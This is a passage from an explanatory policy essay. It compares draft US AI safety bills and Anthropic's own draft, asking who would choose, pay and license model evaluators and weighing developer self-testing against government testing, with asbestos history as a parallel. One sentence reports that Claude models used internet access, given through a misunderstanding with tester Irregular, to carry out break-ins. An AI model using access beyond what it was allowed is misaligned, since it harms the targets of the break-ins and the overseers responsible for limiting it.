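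Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and developers could pay them as long as payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator that found an imminent risk of a kind listed in the draft would have to report it within 72 hours of finishing its assessment. The government could block a model only over a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Hashim argued in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (2026) that this might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today.

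| Proposal | Who would choose the evaluator | Who would pay | Who would license |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July version | The developer | The developer | The Commerce Department, for the largest developers' verifiers |
| SAFE AI Act, December draft | Apparently the government | Unclear | Probably nobody, if evaluators are government staff |
| MONITOR Act | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Anthropic's draft | Apparently the developer | The developer could | Nobody, though evaluators would register |

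None of these proposals was law in early December. The July FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft would both have left evaluators hoping for repeat business from the companies they judged. Unlike Anthropic's draft, the FRONTIER Act would have meant that a verifier could lose its licence for being too lenient.

### The case for developers testing their own models

Developers know their models better than anyone else. They can test a model throughout training, when faults are easiest to fix, and repeat a test the same afternoon if a result looks odd. An outsider who arrives a few weeks before release can do neither. Internal testing also keeps dangerous details among fewer people. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes a complaint about the "aggressive auditing regime" in a June draft of the federal legislation.

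Outside testing can also create hazards. For example, the misunderstanding between Anthropic and its outside tester Irregular gave Claude models the internet access they used for their break-ins.

A developer also has its own reasons to look for faults. Customers leave if a product is dangerous, and victims sue. This incentive is stronger the more of the harm the developer would pay for. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing $10 billion of damage, and fixing it would cost $50 million. A developer that would pay for all the damage faces an expected loss of $100 million, so it has good reason to fix the model. One that expects to pay for only a fifth of the damage faces an expected loss of $20 million, and would save money by taking the risk.

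Legal liability probably gives AI developers a stronger incentive than it gave asbestos companies, whose workers often fell ill decades after exposure. The incentive is weakest for a catastrophe large enough to bankrupt the developer, since a company cannot pay more than it has. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) treats liability for severe harm as the backstop that would give other duties some force, but notes that the principle would be hard to turn into a workable standard.

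These arguments support letting developers do most of the routine testing. They are weaker when a developer is deciding whether a model needs costly safeguards or is safe to release, because an honest answer is then most likely to cost it money. To check such a decision, an outsider needs the test plan, the raw results and enough time to rerun the most important tests.

### Regulators and public funders

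Government testers would not depend on developers for business. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that with only about five leading developers, government tests could be faster and more independent than tests by a new industry of private assessors. It also warns that an approval requirement would be only as strong as the agency's capacity to keep up with new releases.

But governments can put pressure on testers as well. In November, PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) reported that officials at the American testing centre, which is supposed to be an independent part of the Commerce Department, had been asked to report informally to a White House office. An administration that wants its AI industry to win a race might not want to hear that a leading model is dangerous, or might find danger in the model of a company it dislikes. Under the July FRONTIER Act,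 the Commerce Secretary would have appointed the official who licensed verifiers. A fixed term and a duty to publish findings would give such an official some protection.

Public money can also fail to reach the right study. The National Cancer Institute had no stake in asbestos, yet in 1944 it refused Gardner a grant that would have paid for the controls his study lacked. A fund paid for by a levy on AI developers could make the same mistake if a single committee decided which dangers were worth testing. The fund could publish its reasons for refusing proposals and set money aside to repeat studies with alarming but inconclusive results.

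Several separate funders would help too. If each of three funders turned down a sound proposal half the time, all three would turn it down only one time in eight, provided they judged it independently. The 1944 committee had several members, but they deferred to Murphy, so in practice Gardner got one opinion.
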